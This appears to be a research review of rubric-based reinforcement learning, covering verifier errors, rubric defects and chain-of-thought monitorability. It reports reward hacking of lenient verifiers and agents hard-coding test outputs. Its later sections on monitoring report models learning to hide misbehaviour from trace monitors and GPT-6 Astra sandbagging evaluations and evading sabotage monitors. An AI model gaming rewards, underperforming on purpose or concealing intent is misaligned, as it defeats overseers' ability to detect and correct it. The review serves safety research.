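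In the largest subgroup, 32.9% of all cases, the criterion required two things and the response supplied only one. The verifier accepted these responses despite an explicit instruction in the grading prompt to reject them. In another 21.1%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both verifiers and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect general limits of checking rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single model described every failure and a related model sorted them all.

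Peng and colleagues inspected the mistakes of leading models by hand and also found that models accept partial evidence, which provides some independent support. They found the opposite error too, in which a verifier adds requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. The exploitation rate misses this error in the training verifier because it includes only the credits that verifier gives. If the panel models all add the same requirement, the rate counts a deserved credit as wrong.

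### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Consulting three large models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the policy, called the self-internalization gap:

1. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each question.
2. They compute how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in the prompt and without it.
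3. They average the logarithms of the token probabilities and subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the average log-probability per token is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. The tokens are then about 0.74 times as probable without the rubric, since e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric.

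The measure works because the policy writes much better responses when its prompt includes the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave even the untrained policy 0.75 with the rubric, about twice the best score the weakly verified policy reached without it. The gap measures how close the policy comes to writing those better responses without the rubric.

In each of the four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no sign that the weakly verified policies had stopped improving.

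The practical benefit was small, however. For three sizes of policy trained against the weak verifier in medicine, the checkpoint at the peak of the gap had a panel score at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint, while the checkpoint at the peak of the training reward scored 0.45% to 1.81% below the best. The gap also can't be used to identify which criteria the verifier misjudged, and it might stop working if a trainer rewarded the policy for narrowing it.

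### Better verdicts, worse responses

Even accurate verdicts did not guarantee better responses. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the untrained policy with the one trained against the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it did not.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
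|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, so the policy scored higher by adding material, and the rubrics had no criteria to penalise most of the resulting faults. The self-internalization gap did not reveal these faults, because it measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, and it kept narrowing until the end of the run.

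However, the judges without the rubric were not neutral, because their prompt told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate response. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors and gave the lowest score to responses with five or more, so a longer response could score worse than a shorter one with the same share of false claims. Responses that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was no higher. The trained policy may therefore have become less concise without becoming less accurate per claim, although a patient who reads more false statements is still worse off.

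The effect was also smaller on HealthBench, where the rubrics put more weight on faults to avoid. The overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. GPT-5.4's rating of overall quality also fell less with the strong verifier than with the weak one, by 0.95 versus 2.26 in medicine and 0.31 versus 1.65 in science. But no trained policy matched the untrained one in these comparisons.

### How far to trust the panel

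Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel as a stronger reference, but not as ground truth. The panel models agree with one another about 95% to 97% of the time, but they could share mistakes. The researchers therefore compared each model with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails.

| Model | Medicine | Science |
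|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel models | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong training verifier agreed with the experts as well as the panel did, so some of the 15% to 28% of new credit that the panel rejected in the strong-verifier runs may have been deserved. The evidence against the weak verifier is firmer, because it also agreed less with the experts and the policy trained against it got worse on HealthBench. But the experts graded responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and policies trained against a verifier for hundreds of steps are more likely to make unusual errors.

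Other researchers avoid the need for a panel of models by designing tests in which the correct verdict is known in advance. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks with rules that a program can check exactly. It trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately degraded verifiers while the exact checker also scored every rollout. Training against a verifier that was too lenient in one way lowered the true reward in every repetition, and another kind of leniency did more harm. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds known biases into a verifier to study how a policy comes to exploit them. Both papers support the finding that policies learn to exploit lenient verdicts during training.

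### From responses to reasoning traces

Mahmoud and colleagues graded responses of at most 2,000 tokens, so their exploitation rates don't carry over directly to reasoning traces, which can be many times longer. The measurements of length suggest that smaller verifiers would make more mistakes on traces. A trace may also state something and later withdraw it. If a policy divides 16/64 by a common factor, abandons that attempt and then cancels the sixes, a verifier that checks only for the division would credit reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on.

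An outcome reward can limit the harm from a verifier's mistakes. In Sheng and colleagues' design, mistaken credit can't lift a wrong answer above a right one, but it can still favour unsound reasoning among rollouts with right answers.

The training experiments on reasoning offer little evidence about how serious this problem is. Yuan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues trained for 200 steps, which is when the weakly verified medical policy peaked on HealthBench, though step counts are only roughly comparable between experiments. Sheng and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps against a 4-billion-parameter verifier but evaluated the policy by its final answers, which would not reveal undeserved credit for the reasoning.

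## Audits of the rubrics

Even with an accurate verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy learned faults that its rubrics mostly did not penalise. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies rubric defects of this kind so that researchers can look for them before training.

Three experts each read 85 rubrics in four batches. The rubrics came from five collections, two written by people and three generated automatically. The experts criticised the first batch freely, and GPT-5.2 drafted a list of defects from their notes. The experts revised the list after each batch until they had nothing to add. The rubrics grade responses to requests for code, creative writing, research reports and general help, not reasoning, but the eight defects on the list apply easily to rubrics for reasoning too. The examples below concern a problem that asks for the positive solution of x² = 5x.

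| Defect | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "The reasoning is rigorous" | "States that x is not zero before dividing by x" |
| Non-atomic | "Rules out zero, solves the equation and checks the result", scored as one item | Score the three parts separately |
| Ungrounded | "All intermediate results are correct", with no results to compare them with | "Obtains x − 5 = 0, x(x − 5) = 0 or an equivalent equation" |
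| Misaligned or rigid | "Uses the quadratic formula", although the problem allows any method | "Derives 5 from the equation instead of guessing it" |
| Missing criteria | Several criteria for the algebra, none for the condition that x is positive | Add "uses the condition that x is positive" |
| Hackable | "Contains at least three checks" | "Substitutes 5 into the equation and gets 25 on both sides" |
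| Low-signal | "Attempts the problem" and "gives an answer" | Add criteria that weak solutions fail |
| Redundant | "Justifies dividing by x" and "does not divide by x without justification" | Keep one |

Vagueness usually comes from subjective or ungrounded criteria. A low-signal rubric resembles a saturated one. To identify low-signal rubrics, Qi and colleagues' annotators imagine several responses, from weak to excellent, and ask whether the scores would differ. "Gives an answer" fails this test before training starts, while "rules out zero" may pass it and saturate later. To check for redundancy, the annotators ask whether removing a criterion would change anything except the points. Criteria that merely depend on each other, such as "the code compiles" and "the code passes its tests", don't count as redundant.

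Fixing one defect in a criterion can introduce another. Replacing a subjective criterion with "states that x is not zero before dividing by x" makes it rigid, because a literal verifier would deny credit to a solution that factors the equation and never divides by x. The wording "does not divide by x without ruling out zero" accepts both methods, but it would also pass a solution with no working.

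### How common the defects are

The same trade-off appears in Qi and colleagues' counts. The second column below gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between annotators (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). The other columns give the share of rubrics with each defect.

| Defect | Kappa | Human-written | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 0.59 | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | 0.54 | 26.3% | 60.0% |
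| Ungrounded | 0.73 | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | 0.57 | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Missing criteria | 0.69 | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Hackable | 0.74 | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Low-signal | 0.86 | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Redundant | 0.70 | 26.3% | 23.3% |

People wrote more specific criteria than the automatic methods did, but their criteria more often demanded something the task didn't require. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 human-written and 30 synthetic rubrics, so the smaller differences mean little. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 87% of the time, and kappa averaged 0.64. The final round of annotation also seems to have been small, because every agreement rate is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which three annotators would produce with as few as ten rubrics.

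Qi and colleagues then tried to detect the defects automatically on 50 more rubrics. They gave GPT-5.2 the taxonomy and asked it to label each rubric. They also tested three indirect signals: how often four models using the rubric agreed on which of two responses was better, how often three smaller models agreed with GPT-5.2, and how much the rubric score varied across four responses to the same prompt. The table shows F1 scores. The last column, calculated from the prevalences above, gives the F1 of a detector that flags every rubric.

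| Defect | GPT-5.2 | Best indirect signal | Flagging every rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Non-atomic | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Ungrounded | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Missing criteria | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Hackable | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Low-signal | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Redundant | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The best score, 0.86 for subjective rubrics, is hardly better than flagging every rubric as subjective would achieve, because most of them were. GPT-5.2 was more useful for finding rigid, redundant and low-signal rubrics. The indirect signals also had an advantage because Qi and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise F1 on the test set itself.

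Models also disagree about where the defects are. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five models apply the taxonomy to the 1,135 physician-written criteria of HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. Depending on the model, 11.4% to 29.6% of criteria were labelled non-atomic and 1.6% to 41.9% of rubrics were labelled hackable. Average kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the defect, although the same models agreed well (0.74 to 0.88) on whether responses met the criteria. A single model's count of defects is therefore a poor measure of a rubric's quality.

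Counting defects does not show that they do harm. Qi and colleagues found that a judge was more likely to disagree with human preferences when the rubric had more defects, but the correlation was only 0.16. An expanded version of their paper describes a more direct test that inserts one kind of defect at a time into a chosen share of a clean rubric's criteria. The expanded version also adds a ninth defect, miscalibrated weighting, for rubrics that let a response keep most of its score after failing a core requirement.

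### Rubrics that mislead a verifier

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, provide stronger evidence of harm. They measured how a rubric changes which of two responses a verifier judges better. They trained Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B as verifiers on 5,000 pairs, then tested them on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style. The untrained version of each model wrote the rubrics, which consisted of a short explanation followed by yes-or-no questions.

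Most rubrics barely changed the verifier's confidence in the right response. To see whether rubric quality mattered, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics per pair and had GPT-5 score each one from 1 to 5. They kept 300 pairs that had at least one high-quality rubric (4 or 5) and one low-quality rubric (1 or 2).

| Rubric given to the verifier | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
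| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High-quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low-quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Low-quality rubrics lowered accuracy by 10.7 and 11.7 percentage points, a net loss of about 32 and 35 correct judgements out of 300. Tulu3 did worse than chance. But GPT-5 had scored the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one, so a rubric that favoured the wrong response was likely to count as low-quality. The experiment is therefore good evidence that verifiers follow bad rubrics, but it provides less evidence about which defects make a rubric bad.

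The remedy starts by measuring the effect of each rubric on the untrained model's judgement:

margin = log(probability of the right choice) − log(probability of the wrong choice)

A rubric is helpful if it makes the margin positive and larger than it was without a rubric, and misleading if it makes the margin negative and smaller. Suppose the model gives the right response a probability of 0.6 without a rubric, which is a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 gives a margin of 1.39 and is helpful. One that lowers it to 0.3 gives a margin of −0.85 and is misleading. One that lowers it to 0.55 is neither, because the margin shrinks but stays positive.

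For each pair of responses, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled 16 rubrics and kept the most helpful and the most misleading. They trained the rubric writer to prefer the helpful rubric to the misleading one. They also trained the verifier to label a rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before choosing a response. In use, the verifier discards any rubric it labels misleading and judges the pair again without a rubric. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of paired responses.

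| Method | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier, no rubric | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| With its own model's untrained rubrics | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| With rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |

With Qwen3, C2 performed as well as it did with rubrics from a model four times larger, but with Tulu3 it fell 12 points short. C2 used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the verifier without rubrics, but it still scored about two points higher on RewardBench when that verifier used the extra tokens for majority voting. The ability to reject rubrics also made C2 more robust. When the share of low-quality rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen3 verifier fell from 73% to 52%, while C2 fell from 76% to 70%. Leaving misleading examples out of training reduced performance more than removing either the trained writer or the critical verifier.

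These results are about choosing between responses. A trainer who wants to grade reasoning may be less willing to let the verifier discard the rubric, because nobody could then predict the reward from reading the criteria.

### Testing a rubric on another model

Kawabata and Sugawara derive their labels from the model that also writes the rubrics. Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, derive theirs from an independent model. Their system, Proxy-GRM, compares two responses to a question about a picture by writing a rubric, assessing the responses against it and giving a verdict. A separate model, the proxy, then receives the picture, question, responses and rubric, but not the first model's assessment or verdict. The rubric passes if the proxy chooses the response that people preferred.

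The test becomes part of the reward for the model that writes the rubric:

reward = (±1 for its own verdict) + (±1 for the proxy's verdict) + 0.5 × (1 if the format is right)

A correct verdict in the right format scores 2.5 if the rubric leads the proxy to the same verdict, and 0.5 if it leads the proxy to the wrong one. Without the part of the score that depends on the proxy, a model can pick a verdict first and then write criteria to fit it.

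Adding the proxy raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 72.2% to 75.2%. Accuracy on the other two benchmarks barely changed, rising from 85.3% to 85.6% on one and staying at 82.9% on the other. The choice of proxy mattered as much as having one. The best proxy learned by imitating 5,000 assessments from a larger model. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded it for correct verdicts lowered the average over the three benchmarks from 81.3% to 80.0%, about the same as with no proxy. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these rewards taught it to reach correct verdicts through inconsistent assessments, so that it no longer followed the rubric faithfully. With an untrained 3-billion-parameter proxy, the average was 77.9%.

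Rubrics from Proxy-GRM also helped models that were not used in its training. On VL-RewardBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly 36.9% of the time with rubrics from an untrained copy of itself and 54.1% of the time with rubrics from Proxy-GRM. Most of this improvement came from ordinary training on verdicts, since rubrics from the version trained without a proxy gave 52.3%.

A rubric can pass the test even if its criteria have nothing to do with quality. The model sees both responses before writing the rubric, so it can choose any feature that only the preferred one has. If the preferred response happens to open with a greeting, the criterion "opens with a greeting" leads every proxy to pick it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes writing the rubric from the task alone, before the model sees the agent's actions. This prevents such tailoring, but the model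 loses the comparisons that help it find specific criteria.

Applying the test to reasoning would require examples of reasoning that have already been judged. If the trainer used the correctness of the final answer instead, a criterion could pass merely because it predicts correct answers, as "strikes out the repeated digit" did under Sheng and colleagues' correlation filter.

### Separating excellent from good

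For training, judging two very good responses correctly may matter more than judging an average pair correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues derive this in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) from a standard description of reinforcement learning, in which the trainer rewards the policy but penalises it for moving away from its starting point. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

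Let u be a response's rank under the training reward, from 0 for the worst response of the untrained policy to 1 for its best, and let q(u) be its rank by true quality. If the reward equals the rank u, the average true quality after training is

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

The exponential gives most of the weight to high values of u. With β = 0.2, the tenth of responses with the highest rewards gets 40% of the weight and the lowest tenth gets 0.4%, so a mistake at the top matters about 90 times as much as one at the bottom. If the reward ranks the best 40% of responses in reverse order, then as the penalty weakens, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest reward, whose true quality is only at the 60th percentile. Reversing the worst 40% instead would make almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward that ranks only the top 10% correctly soon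 comes close to the best possible result.

The derivation assumes that the reward depends only on true quality, so equally good responses always score the same. A verifier that favours confident wording breaks this assumption, and a policy can then raise its reward without changing the quality of its responses.

The assumptions also exclude ties, which saturation produces, but the same multiplication shows their effect. If the best 40% of responses meet every criterion, the policy eventually chooses among them in their original proportions, and the average response is at the 80th percentile. Saturation therefore stops the policy from improving further, whereas a rubric that ranks the best responses in the wrong order makes it worse.

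Zhang and colleagues' method adds criteria that break such ties:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt.
2. A verifier scores a pool of responses from strong models, and the two with the highest scores form a pair.
3. GPT-4.1 identifies what distinguishes the two and adds or refines criteria accordingly.
4. The process repeats with the new rubric.

If two written solutions to x² = 5x both rule out zero and reach 5, but only one checks the answer by substituting 5 into the equation, that check could become a new criterion.

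They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics from several versions of this procedure. GPT-4.1 judged how often the trained policy's responses beat those of Qwen3-8B. The HealthBench scores are multiplied by 100. The last column gives the share of high-quality response pairs that the rubric ranked correctly, with ties counted as errors.

| Source of the rubric | General win rate | Medical win rate | HealthBench | High-quality pairs |
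|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 30.0 | 40.3% |
| One pair, weaker model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 29.1 | 42.2% |
| One pair, stronger model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 31.6 | 45.8% |
| Four pairs, stronger model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 33.5 | 49.2% |
| Four pairs, several strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 35.1 | 47.9% |

Better responses produced better rubrics, and repeating the comparison helped further. In medicine, the win rate began to fall after about 60 training steps with the prompt-only rubrics, but only after about 160 with those from several strong models. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because the final version trained the best policy even though it ranked slightly fewer high-quality pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences.

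All of these policies wrote responses, and even a good response can often be improved. Mathematical validity leaves less room for improvement. Once two solutions are both sound and complete, a criterion that separates them may only reward elegance. The method is more promising where top-scoring solutions have real faults, like the unsound ones that got full marks from Yuan and colleagues' scorer.

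### Reweighting and removing duplicates

A trainer can also deal with saturation by moving weight between existing criteria. *Focal Reward* (2026) estimates how saturated each criterion is, reduces the weights of more saturated criteria, and rescales all the weights to keep their total constant. For example, if three criteria each have a weight of 1 and are 90%, 50% and 10% saturated, multiplying each weight by the unsaturated share and rescaling gives 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. Fully saturated criteria already cancel out, so the change matters mainly for criteria that most but not all rollouts meet.

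Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric also shifts weight towards criteria that the policy fails. Since each prompt has its own criteria, errors on any one of them are too rare to guide an adjustment. Fan and Yoon therefore group criteria that have the same role and similar importance, and multiply the weights in each group by a shared factor. They base the factor on a separate round of grading, so the training reward doesn't determine its own weights.

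Both methods risk giving more weight to bad criteria because they are rarely met. A policy that always solves quadratic equations by factoring will never meet the criterion "uses the quadratic formula", so the criterion would gain weight when it should be deleted. Agent rubrics written by models often contain similar requirements that the task never stated, which *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* calls phantom criteria. The paper attributes about half of the improvement in its verifier's agreement with people to better rubric design, though it describes that estimate as anecdotal.

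*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes random criteria from the reward during training so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them. Removing criteria independently works badly when several are duplicates. If each of three paraphrases has a 30% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 2.7% of the time. The method therefore groups criteria with similar wording and removes the whole group, so the chance of removing all three is again 30%. The duplicates still count three times when the group is kept.

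*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes those that favor worse responses or repeat other criteria, and gives correlated criteria less weight. It reports more accurate judges and policies that better match human preferences on open-ended responses, but these results are for the combined method and don't show how much removing duplicates contributes.

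Dependent criteria need different treatment because deleting one would remove a real requirement. An agent that opens the wrong file may fail five later criteria because of that one mistake. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* maps these dependencies as a graph and uses it to adjust scores.

### Splitting bundled criteria

Dixit and Hosseini measured the effect of splitting criteria that ask for "at least one of" or "all of" a list. They turned each item into its own criterion, divided the points equally, and had the same model regrade the same responses. Suppose a criterion is worth 6 points and lists two items, and a response has one of them. After the split, the response's credit falls from 6 to 3 if the criterion asked for "at least one of" the items, and rises from 0 to 3 if it asked for "all of" them. If the grader had only become stricter, credit would fall for both kinds of criteria.

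The scores moved as predicted. In the affected conversations on HealthBench Professional, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, and splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 18.9 points. With both kinds split, the overall scores of six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and their ranking did not change. On MentalHealthBench, where more than half of the "at least one of" criteria are penalties, most scores rose. An unchanged ranking is reassuring for a benchmark but less so for training, where the update depends on small differences between rollouts of one policy.

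Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing bundled requirements as separate items, but they acknowledge that the rubric's author may have intended the original rule. In rubrics for reasoning, the original rule is often intended. "Factors the equation, or rules out zero before dividing" accepts two valid methods, and splitting it would halve the credit for a solution that correctly uses one. An "all of" rule can be just as deliberate, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. A trainer can keep the rule and still make the verifier's task easier by asking for a verdict on each part, then combining the verdicts with the intended "and" or "or". This addresses the credit that verifiers wrongly give to half-met compound criteria, and it leaves the rubric's requirements unchanged.

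### Well-formed criteria for the wrong thing

A rubric for simplifying 16/64 might have three criteria: "identifies a digit that appears in both numbers", "removes it from both" and "states the fraction that remains". Each is objective and easy to check, none repeats another, and they would separate rollouts well. But together they describe cancelling the 6s, which is an invalid method even though it gives the correct answer here. Only the "misaligned or rigid" category covers this fault, and an auditor has to know the mathematics to apply it. Qi and colleagues' annotators also agreed least often on this category, at 80%.

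Other faults don't show in the rubric. The criterion "Substitutes the answer back into the equation" passes all eight tests, but a policy could learn to meet it by adding a line of substitution after every answer, without ever changing an answer when the two sides disagree. A grader would be right to mark the criterion as met, even though the check never affects the answer. Detecting this requires examining the trained policy's reasoning, for instance by cutting traces short, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did, and seeing whether the answer changes.

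## Developers' practice and the monitoring of reasoning

If a model adds a useless check to its reasoning because a grader rewards it, the trace becomes a worse record of how the model reached its answer. Developers have other models read these traces for signs of misbehaviour, such as a coding agent writing that it will hard-code the expected output instead of fixing the bug. Some researchers therefore object to grading reasoning in training at all, however good the criteria are.

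### The objection to grading reasoning

The objection builds on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. They argue that reasoning traces in human language give overseers a chance to spot a model's intent to misbehave. They accept that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and warn that the opportunity may be fragile, so they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

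OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a monitor reading an agent's reasoning caught cheating on coding tasks much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. But a model trained against such a monitor can learn to keep misbehaving without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The advantage formula shows how this could happen. Suppose all eight rollouts for a coding problem hard-code the expected output and pass the tests, and two of the traces include an admission of this. A grader that reads the traces gives those two rollouts a reward of 0 and the other six a reward of 1. Their advantages are −1.73 and +0.58, respectively, so the update makes the admission less likely and hard-coding without one more likely. If one rollout had fixed the bug, it would have received the same reward as the six that hard-coded the output without an admission.

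The risk depends on whether the task requires written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models have to write out their reasoning to succeed on hard enough tasks. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the safety nonprofit Redwood Research suggests that training on traces mostly changes whether a model writes down reasoning it could do without. For example, a model can more easily stop mentioning a plan to hard-code an output than leave out algebra it needs to reach the answer.

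### OpenAI's rule and the decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for building safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that training a model is safe. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

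As reported, the rule limits what a grader sees, so it would exclude any rubric that requires reading the hidden trace, whether the rubric assesses mathematical soundness or intentions. A trainer could still grade a worked solution that the user sees, as Xie and colleagues did.

OpenAI had reported a fall in monitorability less than four weeks earlier, when it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning.

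Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports how well models could control their reasoning on more than 13,000 tasks. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to change how it reasoned 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI considers a high rate undesirable because a model that can shape its trace on request might also shape it to mislead a monitor.

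Although Astra is less monitorable, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But monitors produce some of the evidence about behaviour, so lower monitorability makes such results less reassuring.

The trend changed quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not meaningfully degrade monitorability. The company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* in March 2026, and Astra arrived six months later.

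Korbak contributed to a later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which tracks two proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and the second is how well it controls what it writes. Base models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without a written trace, as are models with certain architectures. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both proxies imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

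Astra's architecture raised a separate worry. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of Korbak and colleagues' paper, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. The decline in Astra's monitorability has many possible causes, so it is not evidence about grading in particular, but it suggests that hiding traces from graders is not enough to preserve monitorability.

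### Graders that saw reasoning by mistake

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed training runs in which graders read reasoning that the developers had not meant to grade. According to Redwood Research, a technical error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Graders also saw the reasoning of Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic's priorities about avoiding this were unclear. Anthropic's risk report relied little on monitorability, and Redwood Research concludes that preserving it was not a top priority for the company.

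Redwood Research estimates that someone inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the error that affected 8% of episodes. A random sample of 100 would miss an error that common only about 0.02% of the time, but would miss one affecting 0.01% of episodes 99% of the time. An automatic test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes would scale better.

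The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training rewards. OpenAI later built a system to detect when reasoning had been graded, ran it on past training runs and found that some of its graders had also seen reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the company's account of the incident. The affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, the records of the model's attempts at tasks, for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

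OpenAI checked for damage in several ways:

- It compared the rewards that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measured difference.
- It tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, with no effect on the score, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It deliberately applied reward pressure to reasoning in separate experiments and found that various amounts of it did not change the properties it examined. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

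The score, from *Monitoring Monitorability*, multiplies the share of misbehaving cases that a monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of misbehaving cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears no innocent ones.

The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI and says the evidence removed 80% of the concern raised by the disclosure. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks it down only in those trajectories. Since 1.5% of all trajectories were affected, that is 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times larger, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to omit such statements without any change in its monitorability score. The reviewer estimates a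 roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed concerning statements.

The comparison of graders can't rule out a small effect from seeing the trace. Two versions of a grader's prompt might produce different verdicts 3% of the time, which would hide a 1% effect. If the whole training run had ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, the affected 1.5% would be 150 billion tokens, and 1% of those would still be 1.5 billion.

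The review also warns against focusing on accidental grading. Models trained on the outputs of earlier models may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Rewards for final outputs can also change the reasoning that precedes them, so a rubric applied only to the visible solution may still affect the hidden trace.

### Criteria for soundness and criteria for intentions

A criterion such as "does not plan to exploit the tests" penalises the statements that a monitor looks for, which can train the policy to hide its plans. DeepSeek did something similar when it scored the harmlessness of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning together with its summary. A criterion for mathematical soundness, such as "states that x is not zero before dividing by x", rewards a fuller derivation and does not directly encourage the policy to hide a plan.

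Such criteria would probably help monitoring. If a policy has to state every inference, a monitor has more to check and can detect where an argument lacks support. Yuan and colleagues' rubrics required a stated link between steps, and training on them produced more sound solutions. Jia and colleagues' checkpoints made the answer agree with the reasoning more often, which matters when a monitor is used to predict the answer from the trace.

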